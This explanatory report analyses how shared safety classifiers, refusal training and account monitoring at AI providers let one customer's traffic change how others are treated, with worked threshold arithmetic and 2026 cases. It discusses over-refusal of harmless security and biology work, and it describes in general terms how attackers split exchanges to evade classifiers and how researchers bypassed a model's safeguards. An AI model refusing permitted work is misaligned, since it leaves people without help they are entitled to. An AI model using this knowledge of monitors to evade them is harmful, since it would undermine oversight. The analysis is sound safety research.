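# Cross-customer effects on shared safety thresholds, refusals and monitoring in AI model services

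## What do customers of the same AI model share?

In a shared AI model service, one company, the provider, runs a large AI model on its own hardware, and many other organisations send it requests over the internet. A bank's help desk, a homework app and a security firm may all get their answers from the same model. Each of these organisations is a customer (engineers often say "tenant"). Each customer has its own account with the provider and passes on requests from its own users, called end users.

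The provider adds safeguards to make it harder for people to use the model to build weapons or break into computers. Many of these safeguards apply to all customers. A filter, a trained refusal or a monitoring system is a shared safeguard if it acts on the traffic of more than one customer. One customer's traffic might change how a shared safeguard treats another customer, who has done nothing different. There is little direct public evidence on this. Providers document parts of their safeguards, and researchers have measured some of those parts in isolation, but much of the rest can only be inferred statistically.

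### The path of one request

A small software company might sell a code-review tool built on another company's model. One of the tool's users pastes in the code for a login page and asks whether an attacker could get past it. The request's path, described below, combines what several providers have published, and any one provider's system may differ in some details.

Each request includes a key that identifies the customer's account, and the provider looks up which models that account may use and on what terms. The same rules apply to all customers, but the outcome is specific to each account. OpenAI vets organisations that do security work, and according to its *Cybersecurity checks*, an approval covers only a particular organisation and project. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, Astra refuses a wider range of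 cybersecurity help to accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Customers can also attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, so that the provider can act on that person alone. OpenAI recommends this but does not require it.

The next component is a safety classifier, a separate model that scores how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of these classifiers. OpenAI scans every Astra conversation in two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether the topic is biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Content it flags goes to a slower model, which identifies the category of harm, if any, and blocks high-risk cases. The question about the login page would probably reach that slower model. Customers share these classifiers, although some providers let a customer adjust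 how strict certain filters are.

The model then answers using the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, for every customer who has not paid for a customised version. Customers mainly supply their own instructions and data. The provider trains refusals into the shared weights, which leaves no score to read or cut-off to adjust afterwards. OpenAI has partly addressed this by training a second, more cautious boundary into Astra, which it can switch on for some accounts, but this allows only two settings. Trained models also refuse some harmless requests. On OpenAI's test of harmless biology questions, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusals 98.9% of the time and Astra 97.8%. The difference is slight, as OpenAI says, but needless refusals on the test roughly doubled, and a biology company that switched models would get the new behaviour regardless of its own record.

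While the model writes, further classifiers check the answer. Some of them, called probes, use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes anyway, so they need very little extra compute. When one of OpenAI's probes detects a suspicious pattern, the text stops appearing on the end user's screen until a separate check clears or blocks it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has merged its input and output checks because attackers had learned to split a harmful exchange so that neither half looked dangerous alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran the merged system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the combined score would have led to a refusal in 0.05% of cases. A flag does not always lead to a refusal. When the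 biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model, an arrangement known as fallback.

The last step takes place after the answer has been sent. Microsoft looks for patterns in each customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears in prompts and answers and how severe it is. Authorised employees may then read flagged content, unless Microsoft has approved the customer for modified monitoring. OpenAI sends accounts that cross set risk levels to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. Each review covers one customer's history, but the provider applies its criteria to many customers. Contracts can change this step too. For customers with zero data retention, whose requests and answers the provider does not store, OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests.

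The path includes three relevant safeguards: classifiers with thresholds, refusals trained into the model, and monitoring of accounts over time. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed cut-off gives the login question essentially the same score whatever other customers sent that morning, and the trained model is largely unaffected too. The provider normally has to refit the classifier or retrain the model before one customer's traffic can affect another. Monitoring, by contrast, is designed to accumulate a record, so it can change how an account is treated without any change to the software. For example, when GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI warned that many risky requests in a short time could bring extra checks on every request from the same account, including requests on unrelated subjects.

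### Thresholds, false positives and base rates

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic safeguard mechanism for Google's Gemini models. A classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the safeguard acts if the score is above a threshold, τ. Lowering τ stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that score above τ, and the base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful.

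The table uses invented but plausible numbers for 10,000 requests. Of these, 0.1% are harmful, and the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Let through | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| All | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Of the 109 blocked requests, 100, or 92%, were harmless, even though this looks like a good filter. Harmless requests are so much more common that even 1% of them outnumber the harmful ones. If the base rate were 1%, the same filter at the same threshold would block 90 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones, so only about half of the blocks would be mistakes. A provider that judges its filter by the share of blocks that are justified would see a large improvement, even though the filter had not changed.

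Harm seems to be rare in practice. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's conversation turns would break its harassment policy. That figure counts answers, not requests, so it is not a base rate in the sense used here, but it gives an idea of the scale. When attacks are rare, a poorly chosen threshold can produce mostly false alarms, as an experiment on *prompt injection* shows. Prompt injection means hiding malicious instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or the output of a software tool. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) assumes that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack. At the default threshold of 0.5, a standard probe sent a median of 315,000 out of every million outputs to a second check, even in applications included in its training. At most 10,000 of those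 could have been attacks, so at least 305,000 were false alarms.

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in its cybersecurity classifiers, which block some requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer harmful ones. It can widen or narrow this margin by moving the threshold, and it set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. The threshold is therefore partly a policy decision that Anthropic makes for all its customers.

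A false-positive rate also depends on which customers' requests are counted. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. At the same threshold, it flagged 6.71% of harmless security prompts, such as requests to check code for weaknesses. Suppose a service gets 9,000 harmless requests from an ordinary coding customer and 1,000 from a security customer. At these rates, the probe flags 63 requests from the coding customer and 67 from the security customer. The provider sees an overall false-positive rate of 1.3%, which is nearly twice the coding customer's rate and about a fifth of the security customer's. The security customer sends a tenth of the requests but gets more than half of the false alarms.

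For this reason, a published average is a poor guide to the refusal rate for any particular business. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of Anthropic's system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai, the company's own chat product. A company that sends only chemistry questions could see a quite different change. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the later figure of 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues counted refusals among all queries, including harmful ones. The true false-positive rate on that traffic is therefore probably a little lower, and outsiders cannot tell how it varied between customers.

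### Two meanings of calibration

People in this field use *calibration* in two senses. In the statistical sense, scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so half of the requests with a score of 0.5 should turn out to be harmful. This property depends on the base rate. Suppose the scores are calibrated when 1% of requests are harmful. If the base rate then drops to 0.1%, while harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before, the odds of harm at any given score fall about tenfold, and a score of 0.5 now corresponds to a probability of about 9%. A large new customer that sends only harmless requests could cause such a drop. No customer's blocks would change as long as τ stayed the same, but anyone who read the scores as probabilities would overestimate the danger.

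The other meaning is the choice of the cut-off itself, which is what engineers who write about safety classifiers usually have in mind. Choosing it requires a sample of traffic, and the refusal rate on that sample may not hold for other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but one of these classifiers refused only 0.038% of Anthropic's real traffic. The advantage of a fixed public dataset is that today's customers cannot shift the threshold, because the provider sets it without looking at their requests.

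Kramár and colleagues used real traffic, with personal information removed. They chose the threshold τ that gave the smallest weighted sum of errors, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The sample they used for this contained ordinary prompts and attacks but no harmless security prompts. That may help to explain the 6.71%, since flagging harmless security prompts did not add to the sum, although these prompts are also hard to tell from attacks at any threshold. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards are "still being calibrated", but does not specify which meaning of "calibrated" it intends or whose traffic it uses.

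### Contamination and its routes

Contamination here means a change in how a shared safeguard treats some customers, caused by another customer's traffic or conduct. The code-review company is affected by contamination if the safeguard would have treated any of its requests differently without some other customer's traffic, assuming the company's own requests stayed the same. The security customer in the example above gets more false alarms because of what its own requests look like. That may be unfair, but it isn't contamination, because the false alarms would occur even if it were the provider's only customer.

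There are six routes by which contamination could come about:

- The provider fits a threshold to pooled traffic, so that a customer with a large enough share of the sample moves the cut-off for the rest.
- The provider revises a safeguard for everyone after the conduct of a few users, and harmless requests elsewhere pay for it, much as routine coding and debugging did when Anthropic put a stricter classifier on Claude Fable 5.
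- A penalty falls on a whole account because of one end user, a risk that OpenAI offers safety identifiers to reduce.
- The provider judges unusual activity against a pooled monitoring baseline, a record of normal traffic from many customers, so that a change in one customer's habits alters what counts as unusual for another.
- The serving hardware processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch slightly changes the numbers that come out, which could tip a borderline score over the threshold.
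- The provider retrains a classifier or the model on past traffic and feedback, so that some customers' conversations shape the refusals that all of them meet.

The account penalty fits the definition loosely, since it often harms other end users of the same customer. It belongs on the list because many customers are platforms whose business clients are strangers to one another. Part of the retraining mechanism is documented, since OpenAI includes production data in the data it uses to train Astra's refusals in biology. This does not establish whether any one customer's share of that data has ever made a noticeable difference.

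Contamination is different from a data leak, in which one customer's text reaches another. Providers work hard to prevent leaks, and Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes customers' interactions with the model as "logically isolated". But this isolation does not rule out contamination. If a provider computes one threshold from every customer's scores, only that number passes between customers, and no one can read anyone's text from it.

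A heavy user can tie up the hardware and make everyone else wait, which engineers call the noisy-neighbour problem. This delays answers but doesn't change the safeguard's decision. OpenAI also delays answers while it runs extra safety checks, so customers may not be able to tell the two kinds of delay apart. If the code-review tool suddenly slows down, the cause may be another customer's traffic, or one of the company's own end users may have triggered a check.

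## How can one customer's traffic move a threshold that applies to all?

A fixed threshold does not respond to traffic, so customers can affect one another through τ only if the provider calculates it from a sample that includes several customers' requests. Even then, τ changes only when it is recalculated, manually or automatically. The size of the change depends on the rule for choosing τ and on how unusual the customer whose traffic changed is.

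### Pooled scores are a weighted average

Let Fᵢ(s) be the share of customer i's requests that score s or less, and let wᵢ be that customer's share of all requests. Across the whole service, the provider then sees the distribution

F(s) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(s)

where the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this a mixture. A customer can change it by growing, which raises its own weight and lowers everyone else's, or by sending different requests, which changes its Fᵢ. The other customers' distributions stay exactly as they were, but if the provider reads τ off F, their requests may now meet a different cut-off.

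The simplest rule of this kind flags a fixed share of all traffic. A provider whose reviewers can look at 1% of requests would choose τ so that 1 − F(τ) = 0.01. This rule depends on the weights and counts harmful and harmless requests alike.

Another rule fixes the false-positive rate, so it uses only the harmless part of the mixture. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) defines τ as the 1 − α quantile of the scores of a sample of harmless prompts, where α is the false-positive rate. If α is 1%, τ is the score that 99% of the sampled prompts do not exceed, so those prompts pass. If the sample comes from pooled traffic, each customer counts in proportion to the number of harmless requests it sends.

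A provider might instead aim for a certain precision, the share of flagged requests that really are harmful. If π is the base rate, and G and H are the pooled distributions of harmless and harmful scores, then

precision = π(1 − H(τ)) / [π(1 − H(τ)) + (1 − π)(1 − G(τ))]

With a precision target, the weights affect the threshold through G and H and also through π, because the pooled base rate is itself an average of the customers' base rates. Of these rules, a precision target is therefore the most exposed to one customer's misconduct.

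A threshold does not depend on each customer's share of traffic if it is set on a fixed public dataset or set to catch, say, 95% of a fixed collection of attacks.

### One bland customer and one security firm

In this invented example, a classifier gives each request a raw score, which it then converts to a value between 0 and 1. The raw scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and those of harmful requests follow N(3,1). The provider allows itself to flag 1% of pooled harmless traffic and recalculates the threshold τ whenever the traffic mix changes.

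| Traffic mix | Threshold | False positives, existing customers | False positives, new customer | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers only | 2.33 | 1% | – | 75% |
| Bland customer at 50% | 2.05 | 2% | 0.0025% | 83% |
| Security firm at 20% | 3.65 | 0.013% | 4.9% | 26% |
| Security firm at 2% | 2.60 | 0.46% | 27% | 65% |

The bland customer might be a company that uses the model to sort invoices. Its scores follow N(−2,1), so almost none of its requests come near the threshold. When it grows to half of the volume, nearly all the false positives still come from the other customers. Keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% then lowers the threshold to 2.05, which doubles the other customers' rate. The provider still reports 1% and catches more harmful requests than before, so the change looks like an improvement to the provider.

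The bland customer's share of traffic limits this effect. If that customer sends a share w of the harmless traffic and never triggers the filter, the false-positive rate for the others rises from α to α/(1 − w). A customer with a tenth of the traffic can raise the rate from 1% to at most 1.11%, which few people would notice. Raising it tenfold would take 90% of the traffic.

The security firm's traffic has the opposite effect and raises the threshold. The firm's harmless requests follow N(2,1), much closer to the harmful ones, and the filter would flag 37% of these harmless requests at the original threshold. If the firm reaches 20% of harmless traffic, the pooled false-positive rate rises to about 8%, and the provider has to raise τ to about 3.65 to bring it back to 1%. Existing customers then see hardly any false alarms, but the filter catches only 26% of harmful requests, and that rate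 also applies to requests from end users who have nothing to do with security work.

A small security firm affects the shared threshold far more than a small bland customer does. At 2% of traffic, the security firm cuts detection from 75% to 65%, while the bland customer would move the others' false-positive rate only from 1% to 1.02%. This is because a new customer changes the pooled false-positive rate, at the old threshold, by its share of traffic, w, times the difference between its own rate and everyone else's. That difference is 36 percentage points for the security firm but at most one for the bland customer, since a rate cannot go below zero.

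The direction of these shifts does not depend on the normal distributions. Under a fixed false-positive rate, any customer lowers the threshold if its harmless requests trigger the filter less often than average, and raises it if they trigger the filter more often. The sizes of the shifts do depend on the distributions, and real scores could behave quite differently. The security firm is still a plausible case, because Kramár and colleagues' probe, described above, flagged harmless security prompts almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts.

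*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) states that controlling false positives alone doesn't limit how far the threshold moves or how many harmful requests get through. The security firm example illustrates this general weakness, since the provider meets its 1% target in every row.

### Two rules that react to abuse in opposite ways

Changes in harmful traffic can also move the threshold. For example, with the same two distributions, N(0,1) and N(3,1), one customer's end users might begin an abuse campaign that raises the pooled base rate from 0.1% to 1%.

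Under the rule that flags 1% of all traffic, the extra harmful requests take up much of the allowance, which raises the threshold from about 2.36 to 2.67. The share of harmful requests that the filter catches falls from 74% to 63%. The safeguard therefore becomes more lenient as abuse becomes more common, which is odd for a safety system but understandable if the number of human reviewers sets the limit.

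A precision target has the reverse effect. If the provider wants half of its flags to be correct, it needs a threshold of about 3.39 at the lower base rate, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.035%. At the higher base rate, a threshold of about 2.45 achieves the same precision because many more requests are harmful. The false-positive rate then rises about twentyfold, to 0.71%, for every customer. Precision stays at 50%, so anyone who monitors only precision would miss the change.

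### The base-rate correction

A provider can also keep the threshold fixed and adjust the scores so that they still match real frequencies when the base rate changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses the example of a disease outbreak. A diagnostic classifier trained before the outbreak should give different results for the same symptoms once more people have the disease.

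The correction follows from Bayes' theorem, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) sets out the derivation for any number of classes. With two classes it is simplest in log-odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). If the base rate moves from π to π′, a score p becomes p′, where

log[p′/(1 − p′)] = log[p/(1 − p)] + log[π′/(1 − π′)] − log[π/(1 − π)]

Each request keeps its own evidence, the first term on the right, and every request gets the same shift.

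In the abuse campaign example, the pooled base rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. This raises the log-odds of harm by 2.31, which multiplies the odds by about 10.1. A request that the classifier previously rated 20% likely to be harmful had odds of 0.25. Its odds are now 2.52, or a 72% likelihood. A provider that blocks anything above 50% now blocks this request, though the request itself has not changed. It also blocks all other requests that used to score between 9% and 50%.

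The correction barely changes the ratings of requests at the extremes. A request rated 0.1% goes to 1%, and one rated 99% goes to 99.9%. The ratings that change most are those of borderline requests, the kind that a security or chemistry company sends all day.

The correction also carries over the classifier's existing errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the original score stays the same size in log-odds but may grow or shrink in probability. If the request rated 20% should have been rated 15%, its corrected score is 72% when it should be 64%, so an error of five percentage points grows to nearly eight.

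The correction assumes that harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before and that only their proportions change. A single customer's abuse campaign is likely to violate this assumption, because its requests may all be variations on one trick. In that case, the provider learns about that trick but very little about borderline requests in general.

Pooling causes a further problem even if the assumption holds. In an outbreak, doctors raise their estimate for every patient because any patient might have caught the disease, but abuse by one customer's end users does not spread to other customers this way. Suppose that the abusive customer sends a tenth of all traffic and that everyone else's base rate is still 0.1%. The abusive customer's base rate must then be about 9%. The right correction would raise a score of 20% to 96% for that customer's requests and leave it at 20% for everyone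 else's. The pooled correction gives 72% to both, which is correct on average but too low for the abusive customer and too high for everyone else. Fixing this would require a separate correction for each customer.

Neither Anthropic's papers on Constitutional Classifiers nor Kramár and colleagues' paper on Gemini describes a correction of this kind. Their published methods compare the classifier's score directly with a threshold, so the jump from 20% to 72% is a mathematical result that could occur in a provider's system, not a documented case.

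### How laboratories choose thresholds

The most detailed public accounts come from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both laboratories use real traffic, but in different places.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers in the first version of Anthropic's system. They kept the combination that caught the most attempts in a collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) while staying within three limits on false positives. The system could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic. The total false-positive rate on single-turn WildChat queries could not exceed 5%.

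In the security-firm example, borderline requests influence the threshold in proportion to their volume. The separate limit for OR-Bench, a dataset of borderline requests, has the side effect of giving such requests some protection even if hardly any current customer sends them. However, a real company's requests may not resemble the dataset.

The team used production traffic afterwards, as a check. An early prototype, built to be as hard to defeat as possible, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The team called such rates impractical, and an improved system for the same purpose lowered the false-positive rate to about 1.74%. The design depended on traffic in this sense, because people changed it after seeing the pooled result. If Claude.ai had served mostly chemists, the team would have seen a different refusal rate and might have made different choices.

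The final system's results suggest how much false-positive rates could differ between customers. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of 1,000 WildChat queries about chemistry, compared with an increase of 0.38 percentage points on general Claude.ai traffic. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. A customer whose requests resembled the GPQA questions would, at only 2% of all traffic, add about half a percentage point to the pooled false-positive rate, more than the whole increase on Claude.ai. If the provider then raised the threshold to compensate, protection would weaken for every customer.

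In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues applied their target refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat to two complete systems and to the second stage of a third. On real traffic, the three systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of queries. The highest rate was about twice the other two, which illustrates that a provider using a fixed reference cannot be sure what refusal rate its customers will get.

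The third system's first stage, which uses less compute than its second, had its threshold set differently, to flag the vast majority of the attacks in internal test collections. About 10% of traffic then went on to the second stage. Under this rule, a new customer with borderline traffic would send more work to the second stage and raise Anthropic's computing costs, but would not move the threshold.

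Kramár and colleagues included real traffic in the threshold calculation through their weighted sum of errors. Part of their sample of ordinary prompts was random traffic from a Google product that runs Gemini, a different product from the one that supplied the training traffic.

The formula averages error rates within each dataset, so it does not depend on the real base rate of attacks. A wave of abuse would not change the threshold unless the team added the new attacks to its collection or changed the weights. But a heavy user contributes more prompts than a light one to a random sample of ordinary traffic, so the mixture formula applies to that part of the calculation. Kramár and colleagues do not break the sample down by customer, and nobody outside Google can tell whether any single organisation made up a noticeable share of it.

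Their choice of weights had large effects on the results for the same traffic. An earlier version counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt fifty times as heavily as a missed attack, instead of ten times. With the higher weight, the probe they later selected flagged 0.21% of ordinary coding prompts instead of 0.7%, and 2.01% of harmless security prompts instead of 6.71%, but it missed 16.71% of short attacks instead of 8.58%. A provider's view of which errors matter more can therefore move a shared threshold at least as much as a large customer could. Anthropic's decision to widen the safety margin for Claude Fable 5 also suggests this.

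### Why a provider would ever recalculate

One reason to recalculate is that a threshold set on an unrepresentative sample can flag far more harmless prompts than intended. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that identify jailbreaks from a model's internal signals. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied those thresholds to harmless real-user prompts from the ToxicChat dataset. One detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on which of four small open models it monitored. Recalibrating on real-user prompts improved control of the false-positive rate, so a provider with similar results would have good reason to calibrate on its own traffic.

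These experiments measured the gap between two populations of harmless prompts, and did not involve several customers on a live service. The gap matters because if all customers' harmless requests had the same distribution of scores, changing the weights in the mixture formula would not move the threshold.

Another reason is that the provider may update the model underneath a probe, which can shift all of the probe's scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes at a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the models with updated versions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would have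 missed the problem.

Shire and Kim compared ways to repair the threshold. Scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and choosing τ again brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. A provider could also use live traffic, for example by choosing the new τ so that the same share of requests scores above it as before the update. This is the fixed-share rule again, and Shire and Kim warn that changes in the base rate can distort repairs estimated from live traffic. Stored prompts avoid this problem, but if the provider took them from its customers, they still reflect the traffic mix of the day it collected them, including whichever customer was largest at the time.

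Sample size gives providers a reason to pool as well. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* includes a bound for a threshold that flags a share q of m independent harmless examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-positive rate on new harmless requests is at most

q + √(log(2/δ) / 2m)

If a provider uses 1,000 harmless examples to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, it can guarantee with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 5.3%. With 100,000 examples, that bound falls to 1.4%. The typical error is much smaller than the bound allows, but a provider that wants a firm guarantee at low rates needs more harmless examples than many individual customers could supply. The bound also assumes that new requests come from the same distribution as the sample, so it no longer applies if the traffic mix changes, however large the sample was.

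### Does any provider refit thresholds automatically?

No provider has publicly disclosed a system that automatically refits a shared safety threshold to its customers' traffic. The papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe researchers choosing thresholds for a particular version of a classifier, rather than a program recalculating them regularly.

Anthropic does document that people revise its classifiers. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it promises to gather users' feedback on false positives and "continually refine" the classifiers. Offline monitoring, which examines interactions without having to respond in real time, measures how often the classifiers make mistakes. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks, partly by generating many similar attacks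 and training on them. Vetted customers can get exemptions from certain classifier actions.

One customer could influence others through this process, although less mechanically than in the worked examples. A company that reports many false positives might persuade Anthropic to relax a classifier for everyone, and its influence would depend on how much it complains as well as how much traffic it sends. Exempting that company would address the same complaint without changing anything for other customers. Anthropic does not say how it weighs complaints from different customers, or how often complaints lead to a new threshold.

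The lack of disclosure is only weak evidence that automatic refitting doesn't happen, because providers have reasons to keep such details private. Sharma, Tong and colleagues say they left some details out to protect the system. Researchers are working on automatic refitting. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes a maintenance loop that repairs an application's safety layer as its traffic shifts, and retrains the classifier only if the repair doesn't succeed within a set number of labelled examples. The loop is meant to keep the safety system's agreement with the deployer's policy above a promised minimum.

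That proposal concerns the traffic of a single application. If a provider ran the same loop on pooled traffic, the agreement rate between the safety system and the policy would be an average weighted by each customer's share of requests. Suppose one customer sends 90% of requests, and the agreement rate is 99% on those but only 60% on the other customers' requests. The average would be 95.1%, so a loop with a floor of 95% would not trigger a repair.

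Some commentators treat pooled tuning as established fact. In a June 2026 blog post, *Your Provider's Safety Filter Is Product Policy You Can't Edit*, Tian Pan asserts that providers tune their filters to a "blended population" in which consumer chat dominates. Pan describes a tool for doctors whose refusal rate rises from 3% to 11% after a provider updates its filter for another product. Pan names no company and gives no source for the claim or the figures, so the story is best read as an illustration.

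The published methods support part of Pan's claim. Anthropic set several of its thresholds using WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT that may be very different from a hospital's traffic. But Pan's clinical company could face a badly fitting filter even if Anthropic never used other customers' traffic to set the threshold.

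## Have providers changed everyone's filters because of a few users?

In June 2026, Anthropic trained a stricter safety classifier for Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests from programmers who had nothing to do with the research. This change was a deliberate decision by people at Anthropic, not a result of the threshold arithmetic described in the previous section.

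The table compares this change with others from 2026. Two of them concern Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses a model to write and run code with little supervision.

| Change | Trigger | Who it affected | Duration | Contamination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Opus 4.7 with cybersecurity blocks, 16 April | Anthropic's preparation for stronger models | Customers with security-related requests | Open-ended | Possible, through lessons for later models |
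| Launch of Fable 5 with a wide safety margin, 9 June | Fear of misuse | Mainly customers in biology, chemistry and security | Until 7 August for much of biology | Mostly no |
| Suspension of Fable 5, 12 June | US export controls | Everyone | 19 days | No |
| Stricter Fable 5 classifier, 1 July | Amazon researchers' report | Customers who write and debug code | Open-ended | Yes, in a broad sense |
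| Narrower Fable 5 biology classifier, 7 August | Planned revision | Customers with health and biology questions | Open-ended | No sign of it |
| Rerouting of Codex requests to an older model, February | Apparent fault at OpenAI | Some users of GPT-5.3-Codex | Unknown | No |
| New review prompt in Codex, 9 July | Faulty update | Users of automatic review on the new version | 4 days | No |

### A trial run on Claude Opus 4.7

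Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests. The earlier Opus 4.6 had no such safeguards, according to Anthropic. The company planned to use what it learned from running the Opus 4.7 safeguards to design ones for more capable models. Users complained about the new blocks, but complaints can't show how often a filter goes wrong, because people whose requests go through have no reason to post about it.

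Under the plan, customers' use of one model could affect how the next model treats other customers. Suppose a bank's requests to Opus 4.7 helped Anthropic set a threshold, and Anthropic then used the same threshold for Fable 5. The bank's traffic would have affected companies that had never used Opus 4.7. Anthropic launched Fable 5 less than eight weeks after Opus 4.7 and described its classifiers as an extension of earlier work, so some lessons probably did carry over. Anthropic has not said which ones, and outsiders can't tell whether any one customer's traffic mattered.

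### Fable 5's wide safety margin

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model of Fable 5's class, only to a limited group of organisations that defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a successor to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and to everyone as Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra classifiers.

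Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists what the new classifiers detect: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work that could speed up frontier AI development, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average covers very different customers. Most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8, so a biology homework app would have got most of its answers from the weaker model, while a payroll company would have noticed almost nothing. If biology customers accounted for 3% of all sessions, every one of their sessions could have included a fallback and the average could still have been below 5%.

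Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It wants the classifiers to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and allow benign ones, such as debugging. For now, it also blocks high-risk work, including penetration testing, in which security firms attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The fourth group is low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass, but the classifiers still block "a large fraction" of them, and these blocks make up much of the safety margin.

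Anthropic chose the margin before Fable 5's public launch, so the margin is a shared setting and the false positives it causes aren't contamination. The distillation classifier is a less clear case. Anthropic said it added the classifier because it had already found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities. Some earlier users' conduct therefore contributed to a check that now applies to everyone's requests, although Anthropic gave no figure for how many harmless requests it flags.

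Other customers have also lost some privacy because of possible attackers. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of Fable 5's class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds, so a business that relied on zero data retention could not have it with Fable 5. Anthropic wanted the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives.

One safeguard changed within two days of the launch because of public criticism. The classifier for AI development originally weakened Fable's answers without any notice to the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and abandoned the secrecy after researchers and developers protested. By 11 June, Anthropic was openly sending flagged requests to an Opus model. A spokesperson warned that users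 might see more false positives while the company refined these classifiers. The critics were objecting to Anthropic's own rule, so this is a marginal case of contamination at most. It suggests that loud complaints can change a shared safeguard faster than a shift in traffic would.

### The Amazon report and the suspension

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working.

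The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a Glasswing partner, and its cloud service sells access to Claude. Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, linked the government's decision to discussions involving Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the order a misunderstanding and argued that one narrow bypass should not force the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. It described the findings as a few minor, known software flaws. The company's fuller account on 30 June added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found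 the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Some US organisations had regained Mythos 5 earlier, after the government gave its approval on 26 June.

The suspension affected more people than any other event in the table, but it isn't contamination in the sense used here, because no filter changed its treatment of anyone's requests. The order covered only foreign nationals, but American users lost access too, which shows what can happen when a provider can't tell its users apart.

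### A stricter classifier for one technique

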